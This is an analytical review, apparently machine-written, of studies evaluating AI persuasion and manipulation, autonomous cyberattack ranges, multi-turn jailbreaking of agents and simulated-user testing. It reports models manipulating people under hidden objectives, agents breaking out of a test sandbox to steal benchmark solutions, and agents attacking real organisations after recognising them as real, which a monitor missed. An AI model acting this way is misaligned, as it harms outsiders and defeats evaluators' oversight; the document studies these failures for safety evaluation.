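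Most of the approaches in that study moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. If conversation were more persuasive by the same proportion as in the larger experiments, the difference would be only about one or two points, which a smaller study could easily miss. Motivational interviewing also had no significant effect on opinions about immigration, which fits the weak results for deep canvassing. A chat in which the persuader mostly asks questions may contain fewer arguments than a good paragraph.

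Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, also found no difference. They asked 200 Hebrew-speaking participants five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. Each participant then either discussed the questions with a partner on Telegram or read paragraphs the partner had written. Half of the participants had a GPT-4 chatbot as their partner, and half had a human. Participants changed 19.2% of their answers after talking to the chatbot and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. The figures for human partners were 23.6% and 21.2%.

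Each group had 50 people answering five questions, so the chatbot's figures amount to 48 changed answers out of 250 after conversation and 46 out of 250 after reading. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −6 to +8 percentage points. A 41% lead like GPT-4o's would be a difference of 7.5 points, so the experiment cannot rule out an advantage that large.

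The outcome measure was also crude. A yes-or-no answer misses any change of opinion short of a reversal, and Havin and Kleinman counted every changed answer, whether or not it moved towards the partner's view. Some people who agreed with the chatbot at the start changed their answers after reading its paragraphs, and those changes look more like noise than persuasion. Havin and Kleinman interpret their Bayesian tests as strong support for no difference, but a small study with this outcome measure is weak evidence against a lead of a few points.

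The larger experiments found that conversation was more persuasive than a single message across two different models and thousands of participants, so they deserve more weight. The contrary results are still a good reason not to multiply every single-message score by 1.4 or 1.5. The size of the advantage probably depends on what the model does with the extra turns.

### Models against expert human persuaders

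For someone planning an influence campaign, the useful comparison is often between a model and the people they could otherwise employ. In the 2024 single-message experiment, no model was significantly more persuasive than human researchers. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the models beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Models' lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
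| Members of the public | 8.2 |
| Members of the public who had done best in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for about eight hours of coaching, practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at points in their own earlier conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The model with limits on its length and speed was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a 95% interval for the difference of −1.7 to +1.6 points.

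A one-message test would show little of the model's advantage in writing speed. Slow typing doesn't hold back a human who has an hour to write 200 words, but in a live conversation the human took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the model produced nearly 300 almost at once. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the models had also improved.

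The chat platform may have exaggerated the gap. It disabled pasting and prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Real campaigners can prepare text in advance and paste it in, which would reduce the model's advantage in volume. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and a friend or a doctor might do much better.

### From opinions to actions

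People can agree with an argument without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether conversations with a model would lead people to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament. The signing rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than in a control group that had talked to a model about a neutral topic.

The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on actions, either across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one study or across eight persuasion strategies in another. Prompts that stressed information had larger effects on opinions but not on behaviour. There is good evidence that factual claims are important for changing opinions, but they may not be for changing actions. A developer that measured only opinions could therefore identify the wrong strategy as the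 most dangerous.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 could persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. They instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, and compared it with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude and the canvassers both used conversation, so the experiment does not show how much a single written appeal would have raised.

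In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. How much this fading matters depends on the harm. A lasting change in public opinion would probably require repeated conversations, but a fraudster only needs the victim to stay persuaded long enough to send the money.

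### Manipulation in three domains

Persuasion and manipulation overlap but are not the same. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The team at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and Google included some of the results in its safety reporting on the model.

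Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. A third of them read six cards with prewritten, one-sided arguments. The others talked for at least five turns with Gemini, which argued for one option. In half of those conversations, Gemini was told to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other half, it had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

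The researchers recorded whether participants' existing beliefs grew stronger or reversed. They also recorded whether participants would make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and whether they would give up or risk part of a bonus payment. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned only afterwards. The table shows where the groups differed significantly.

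| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief grew stronger | Both chats beat the cards | Both chats beat the cards; manipulative chat did best | Chat without manipulation instructions did worse than the cards |
| Belief reversed | Both chats beat the cards | Both chats beat the cards | Manipulative chat beat the cards and the other chat |
| Commitment in principle | Both chats beat the cards | No difference | No difference |
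| Money | No difference | Both chats beat the cards | No difference |

In the health study, conversation clearly did worse than prewritten text. Akbulut and colleagues suggest two reasons. The health cards took the form of reviews from a focus group, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' views and search summaries on the other cards. Gemini's safety training may also have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants in the health study rated Gemini as more repetitive and less knowledgeable than participants in the other domains did.

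The cards and the chats differed in content, apparent source and format, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being able to respond. A weak set of cards would make the same chatbot look more dangerous. If the researchers had turned the chatbot's best arguments into cards, the comparison would have come closer to measuring the effect of conversation.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 follow-up comparisons. For instance, they were more likely to make commitments about health and public policy, although their existing beliefs in those domains strengthened less often. A result from British or American participants may therefore be a poor guide to a model's effects elsewhere.

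### Counting manipulative cues

Measuring how often a model tries to manipulate people would be cheaper than running tests with people. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check Gemini's replies about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not.

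These rates are per reply, and a person in a conversation reads several replies. If cues occurred independently, at least one would appear in about 84% of five-reply conversations at the higher rate and 37% at the lower one. The true shares are probably smaller, because a model that uses a cue once may be more likely to use one again. Even so, a modest rate per reply can mean that a large minority of users encounter manipulation.

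Gemini was not clearly more effective when it manipulated more often. In the public policy study, replies with manipulative cues were more than three times as common under the manipulative instructions, yet the two chat conditions did not differ significantly on any outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in belief.

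These correlations don't show which cues work. Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the cue and the failure. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. Randomly assigning the model one cue at a time would be a much better test of which cues work.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports a similar result. Instructing a Llama model to use fabricated information increased its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not make it significantly more persuasive. The increase in inaccuracy was small, so this is only a weak test of whether lying helps. But in the later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate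 claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Inaccuracy may give a persuader little direct advantage but also do it very little harm.

Counting manipulative cues is still useful because it measures how often a model tries to bypass someone's reasoning, which Akbulut and colleagues regard as a harm in itself, even if the attempt fails. The count does not measure what these attempts achieve.

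### Chat format and the instruction to persuade

A shopping experiment shows that an effect found in a comparison can easily be attributed to conversation when it comes mostly from something else. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of participants would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each handled some of the chat conversations.

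| Condition | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books placed first | 22.4% |
| Chat, sponsored books placed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The abstract compares 61.2% with 22.4%, a near tripling, but the two conditions differ in both format and instruction. Moving from a search engine to a chat without an instruction to persuade added 4.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Adding that instruction raised the figure by another 34.4 points. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the models' persuasiveness rather than the conversational format.

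That conclusion fits the data, but the experiment doesn't fully test it. The experiment shows that chat without persuasion does little, but no group used the search engine with persuasive descriptions written by a model. If such descriptions had also led about 60% of people to choose a sponsored book, conversation would have added almost nothing. If only 30% had chosen one, the instruction would have worked mainly because the model could carry it out in a conversation.

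The transcripts again suggest that the amount of text matters. Models told simply to persuade wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another book. For models told to hide the persuasion, the difference was 29 words. The tactics that best predicted the choice of a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly and briefly. As with the manipulative cues, the models chose when to use these tactics, so the associations may not be causal.

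Hiding the persuasion made it less effective but harder to notice. In the hidden-persuasion group, 14.6% of participants reported any bias, compared with 22.3% when the model persuaded openly. The labelled and hidden versions ran about two weeks after the other three, so comparing the two batches requires assuming that similar people took part in both. The stakes were low in all five groups. After choosing, participants could swap their book for one dollar, and roughly two-thirds did. Persuading someone to pick a particular book is much easier than persuading them to risk their savings.

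### Conversations that last a week

Some of the most damaging manipulation takes longer than any of these experiments. In romance-baiting scams, criminals spend weeks or months building an emotional relationship before steering the victim towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the trust-building stage with volunteers, who believed they were in a study of online relationships.

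Each volunteer exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a trained human, and the other was an AI system that was built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and posed as a human. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, the AI succeeded with 46% (about ten people) and the human with 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the AI than in the human.

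With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if everyone who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, and about 18% of the time if nobody agreed to both. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and those who found the conversations unconvincing may have been more likely to leave.

The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with a different pretext, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app itself. The human partners had six hours of training and took part as a regular work duty, whereas Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and a more desperate motivation. The result is therefore weak evidence that the AI would outperform criminals, but it shows that a 2025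 model could keep up a false identity for a week well enough to win some people's trust.

The experiment cannot show how much the week of conversation contributed, because all the volunteers had it before they received the request. Asking a randomly chosen half of the volunteers to install the app on the first day would have measured this. The volunteers also sent far more messages to the AI than to the human, so the effect of a better relationship is hard to separate from the effect of more conversation.

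## Agents that act over many steps

A chatbot affects the world only through the people who read its replies, while an agent can also use tools, such as running commands on a computer. Evaluators can therefore test whether an agent completes a harmful task by itself. Cyberattacks suit this kind of test especially well because an agent can carry out a whole attack on simulated computers.

### How an agent test works

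Evaluators set a goal that they can check automatically, such as retrieving a hidden piece of data. They give the agent tools and an environment to use them in, which may be one vulnerable program or an imitation of a company's whole network. At each step, the model reads the goal and the record so far, chooses an action and receives the result, which is added to the record. A run ends when the agent achieves the goal, gives up or reaches a limit on tokens, actions, time or money.

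Evaluators keep a log of every action and its result. They use it to find where a failed run went wrong and to check whether a successful run solved the task as intended. On long tasks, they also define milestones, so that an agent that completes most of the task scores higher than one that makes no progress.

A multiple-choice question about computer security tests only what a model knows. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a working system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Retrieving the flag proves success, so nobody has to judge how useful a reply looks. But these challenges can be very short. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) describes a difficult one that GPT-5.5 solved in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, at a cost of $1.73.

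That challenge came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that has tested models on 95 such challenges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* points out that even expert-level challenges test single skills, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines and takes human experts hours, days or weeks. To test whole attacks, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges.

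### Reliability over many steps

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To complete 80% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right about 98.9% of the time.

This calculation assumes that one failed step ends the run. But a capable agent may notice that a command has failed, work out why and try something else. If it repairs a share c of its failed steps, its success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p) × c. The table shows the effect for an agent that gets each step right on the first try 95% of the time.

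| Share of failed steps repaired | Success per step | 20-step task | 32-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% | 19% |
| Half | 97.5% | 60% | 44% |
| Four-fifths | 99% | 82% | 72% |

An agent that scores 99% on single steps completes more than twice as many runs of a 20-step task as one that scores 95%, so a short test can hide most of the difference between them. A test that stops after one reply also gives agents no chance to correct their mistakes.

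Some mistakes, however, cannot be repaired. An intruder who sets off an alarm, for example, may lose access for good. Every repair also uses some of the budget, and the agent must notice a failure before it can repair it, which is easy when a program crashes and hard when a wrong assumption produces no error. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that many earlier models gained little from extra budget because they lost track of their progress, recovered poorly from failures and planned badly over long tasks.

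### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A pass-or-fail score alone would not have distinguished Opus 4.6 from a model that completed no steps.

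Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level isolated challenges. If each of the 32 steps had been as hard as one of those challenges, and a single failure had ended the attempt, the agent would have completed the range about once in 24,000 attempts. It did far better because many steps were presumably easier and because it could recover from mistakes. Multiplying success rates on short challenges is therefore a poor way to predict performance on a long attack.

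A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes results of six successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones and three in ten on the Cooling Tower range. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

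Neither result showed what the models could do against a well-defended network. AISI cautioned that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that it did not penalize agents for actions that would have set off an alarm. It then built harder ranges, and in December it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers of The Last Ones had planted a route to compromise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, so an agent has to find one that nobody intended.

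The table combines AISI's results with run counts from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Its times and costs come from the technical report, as reported in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
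| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both successful models worked without human help and did original security research, which AISI had not observed on its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a similar network. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show how the public versions would behave. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The agents also began with more access than AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

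GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so these conditions did not make the task easy for every model. The comparison between models is better supported than any conclusion about real companies. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. These results show that it is reliable on Zero Energy, but they cannot establish what share of company networks it could compromise, because all twelve attempts were on one network. AISI notes that Zero Energy is small and, unlike most organisations' networks, uses no cloud services.

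Isolated challenges show a less abrupt improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Over many steps, a moderate gain like this could compound into a change from no successes to success on every attempt. For example, on a 50-step task, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 200 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in about 60% of attempts. But results from one range cannot confirm this explanation, because Zero Energy may contain a single obstacle that GPT-5.6 Sol could never pass and the newer models always could.

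### How the token budget changes the result

When AISI tested the same models under different token budgets, the success rate on its isolated challenges rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of the tasks. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. One run is therefore cheap, but a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several runs of each.

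A small budget affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled human would take. The fitted relation is a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long requires five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which here means how long a person takes to complete tasks that the model finishes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

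Zero Energy's main result would have been very different under the smaller token budgets. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least six of its twelve runs would have counted as failures under a limit of 50 million. Readers could have concluded that the model was unable to do the task when it had only run out of tokens.

The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. AISI had estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the time horizon of leading models on its cyber challenges doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which makes the doubling time about 63% as long. The trend was steeper because newer models made better use of the extra budget.

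Extra tokens did not help on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, where every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI concludes that a larger budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. This fits the repair calculation, since an agent has no reason to fix a step if it cannot tell that the step failed. AISI's conclusion also suggests that results on cyber tasks may not carry over to planning a biology experiment, where laboratory feedback may take days.

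Beyond a certain point, a larger budget mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. Irregular has proposed a measure that captures this:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

With a very small budget, hardly any attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. This cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra spending goes on runs that fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success matters to an attacker with limited money. It can be smaller than the budget needed to reveal everything the model can do, because the model may solve a few very hard tasks only in expensive runs.

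### From an agent's score to human uplift

Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a trial, like those in biology, that compares people attempting cyberattacks with and without a 2026 model.

An agent's score is still some guide to uplift, because a cyberattack involves no hands-on laboratory work. In the formula A × (q − p₀), a beginner who could never break into a network alone has a p₀ of about zero. The beginner's q is close to the agent's own success rate if the agent can work unaided and the beginner can set it up, choose a target and supply the initial access that a range provides. Experts have a higher p₀, so the agent may mainly save them time.

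Experts could also get more out of the agent, since AISI expects that human steering, a larger budget or better supporting software could each improve the results. But people can also make a model do worse, as the biology trials and ChatBench showed, so only a trial with human users would show which effect is larger for which users. AISI's tests also ran with the safeguards off, which in effect set factor A to 1, while a user of a public model has to get past whatever safeguards the developer has added.

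### Illicit help over several turns

Most tests of whether agents help with harmful tasks use a single instruction. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compares this design with testing by an adaptive adversary, using 44 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, each worded in four ways. In the single-turn test, the agent received one prompt and could then use its tools. In the multi-turn test, an automated adversary responded to what the agent did, trying up to ten separate approaches to each request, with at most ten turns per approach.

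A program scores the agent's actions. It checks, for example, whether the agent used the right tools in the right order with suitable inputs, and awards up to 100 points based on the share of checks passed. The multi-turn score is the best result from any approach. The last column gives single-turn scores on harmless tasks, where available, as a rough measure of ability.

| Agent | Harmful, single-turn | Harmful, multi-turn | Harmless, single-turn |
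|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 | 77.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 | – |

Three scores roughly doubled from the single-turn test to the multi-turn test, while Gemini 3 Flash's rise was within the margins of error of about 6 points either way. Gemini 3 Flash was the most compliant agent on the single-turn test but only the third most on the multi-turn test, so the single-turn test alone would have misidentified the agent most open to misuse. Qwen3-Next's multi-turn score on harmful tasks came close to its score on harmless ones, which suggests that its safeguards held back little of its ability. This comparison somewhat overstates the adversary's success, because the harmful-task score is the best of several approaches, while the harmless-task score comes from one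 prompt.

The same imbalance affects the main result. The adversary had up to 100 turns per request and the single-turn test had one, so part of the gap may come from retrying rather than adapting. But more turns are clearly not enough by themselves. Talokar and colleagues also tried a multi-turn method for chatbots, with up to five approaches per request, and it scored below the single-turn prompts on all five agents. Their own adversary, when also limited to five approaches, scored only about 9% lower than with ten.

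A final success rate also ignores how quickly the adversary succeeded. Talokar and colleagues therefore add up the share of requests that had succeeded after each approach:

RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)

Dis(s) is the share of requests that had succeeded by approach s, and RMJD stands for restricted mean jailbreak discovery. Suppose that attacks on two agents each end with a 60% success rate. If all the successful requests against the first agent succeed at the first approach, its RMJD is 6.0. If those against the second succeed only at the tenth, its RMJD is 0.6. The second agent would be much safer against an adversary with little time.

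Checking an agent's actions also helps catch failures that graders miss when they read only text. In some conversations, an agent satisfied the automated judge by answering from its own knowledge instead of using the tools the task required. Success rates and action scores were strongly correlated (0.96), but Talokar and colleagues recommend reporting both.

On Qwen3-Next, a defensive filter that examined each user message reduced the multi-turn score in English by only 3.8%. An added safety instruction reduced it by 38.9% but also lowered the score on harmless tasks by 5.7%. The filter may have had little effect because few of the messages looked harmful when read alone, a weakness that a test using one openly harmful prompt would not reveal.

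### When tests reach real systems

A realistic test environment makes an agent's score more informative, but it also makes the agent's mistakes more dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the models were trying to get the solutions to the cyber benchmark they were taking. If they had submitted stolen solutions, an evaluator who checked only the answers would have wrongly credited them with solving the problems. The evaluator would have needed the log of their actions to detect the theft.

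OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among runs that its first search had missed.

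In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed before the public repository removed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued in all four runs. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. But when Anthropic later re-ran that model from earlier points in the log, it usually kept attacking.

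Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. After a fuller investigation, it concluded in September that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The strongest evidence came from editing the Mythos 5 log to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

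The two explanations imply different remedies. Closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents whatever the models' reasoning, while better-behaved models would have stopped even with it open. Evaluators need both, as AISI's experience shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 AISI runs (21%). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice, but has since stopped doing so.

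Isolating an agent from the internet may make it score lower than it would if real attackers were using it, since they can look up documentation and download software. This underestimate is easier to accept than harm to outsiders, and evaluators can reduce it by putting useful material inside the closed environment.

The incidents also show that evaluators cannot rely on the prompt alone to keep an agent away from outside systems. They have to block outside connections in the network itself and test the block before a run starts. The block also has to withstand the agent's attempts to get past it, since OpenAI's models found a way through one that was supposed to be closed. The prompt should still tell the agent which systems it may attack, which none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did.

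Checking a sample of logs afterwards would rarely catch such events. With six such runs in 141,006, a random sample of 100 logs would have had a 0.4% chance of including any of them. Automated monitors can read every log, but their reliability depends on what they examine. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, the ones that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that examined the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it, too, to classify the environment as simulated.

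## Simulated users and automated testers in place of people

A conversational test needs someone to talk to the model, unlike a test in which an agent attacks a simulated network. People are slow and expensive in that role, so many evaluators use a language model instead. Laban and colleagues used a simulated user, and Talokar and colleagues used an automated adversary.

How closely a simulated user or automated tester must resemble a person depends on its role. An automated attacker only has to obtain a harmful reply, whether or not a person would have used the same words. A simulated novice has to make the mistakes that novices make, and a simulated target of persuasion has to resist the arguments that people resist, because otherwise the score reflects the simulator's behavior instead of the model's effect on people.

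### How the loop works

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, is a typical example. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model, the auditor, plays the users and simulates the tools. The target is the model under test, and a third model, the judge, scores the transcript. Most tests of this kind follow similar steps:

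1. Evaluators write a persona and a goal, such as a cautious saver close to retirement who wants to know where to put a pension.
2. The simulated person sends a first message.
3. The model under test replies.
4. The simulated person reads the conversation so far and writes the next message. Some tools also let the tester go back to an earlier point and try something else.
5. The exchange continues until it meets a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of turns.
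6. A grader reads the transcript and scores it.

Bias can enter at every step. The persona may be too trusting, the simulated person may explain itself too well, and the stopping rule may end the conversation before a failure appears. Using related models in several roles adds the risk of shared blind spots. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a guide to one version of the tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the auditor, Claude Opus 4.6 is the judge and GPT-5 mini is the target. If the two Claude models share a blind spot, the auditor may never probe for a certain failure and the judge may miss it if it occurs. If the target were also a Claude model, the judge might be more lenient towards a familiar style.

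### One model as both victim and judge

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test of manipulation, has several of these problems. It ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios about everyday decisions, with four turns in each conversation. GPT-4o played the human and also judged the transcripts, scoring 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10 and the simulated human's resistance from 0 to 1.

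The simulated human's instructions gave it a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted one of its weaknesses. If it followed them literally and all four of the assistant's replies targeted a weakness, it would waver at least once in 76% to 97% of conversations (1 − 0.7⁴ and 1 − 0.4⁴). The researchers therefore partly decided in advance how persuadable the simulated human would be.

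The other two roles also had leading instructions. Each model under test received a hidden objective and a description of the user's vulnerabilities, and had to plan how to reach the objective. The scores therefore don't show how often a model would manipulate an ordinary user unprompted. The judge had instructions to identify as many strategies as possible and not to give a zero lightly, which probably raised every model's score.

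Yue and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation and resistance, and conclude that stronger manipulation had a greater impact on the user. But the same judge produced both scores in the same reply, so listing many manipulative tactics may have led it to give a low resistance score regardless of how the user responded. The correlation also uses 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, which hides most of the variation between conversations.

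Human annotators scored 1,680 of the transcripts, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.459, which means the two sets shared only about 21% of their variation (0.459²). This is moderate agreement at best, although Yue and colleagues call it strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The annotators used the scale very differently from one another, but this doesn't explain the low correlation, because the researchers standardised each person's scores before calculating it.

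Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote most of the scenarios and was one of the four models with the highest manipulation scores. Writing them may have affected its score, but the other three scored about as high without writing any. The ranking may be roughly right despite all these problems. However, the test has no human targets, so it provides no evidence of how much any of the models would influence a person.

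### Simulated patients and real ones

A medical trial allows a much more direct check, because real and simulated users did the same task with the same models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant read a description of an illness, named conditions that might be relevant and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the ten descriptions and agreed on the right level of care for each.

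The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a model had 1.76 times the odds of successfully naming conditions compared with people who had one, which implies a success rate of at most about 48% for the control group. A developer who compared the simulated users with that control group would have estimated an uplift of at least 12 percentage points, even though the real effect was negative.

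People using models did worse than the models alone, mostly for two reasons. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations with people, often because people had left out important details. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. Second, people named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions on people's final lists were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study also often scored lower than the models they were using.

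The simulated users were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in all ten conversations or in none. They also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. In a line relating the two sets of scores, a slope of 1 would mean that human scores rose one point for every point that simulated scores rose. For naming conditions, the slopes for the three models were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which means no relationship. For the level of care, they were between 0.20 and 0.33. Those slopes could understate the relationship, because simulated scores that jump between 0% and 100% flatten the line even when they rank the scenarios correctly.

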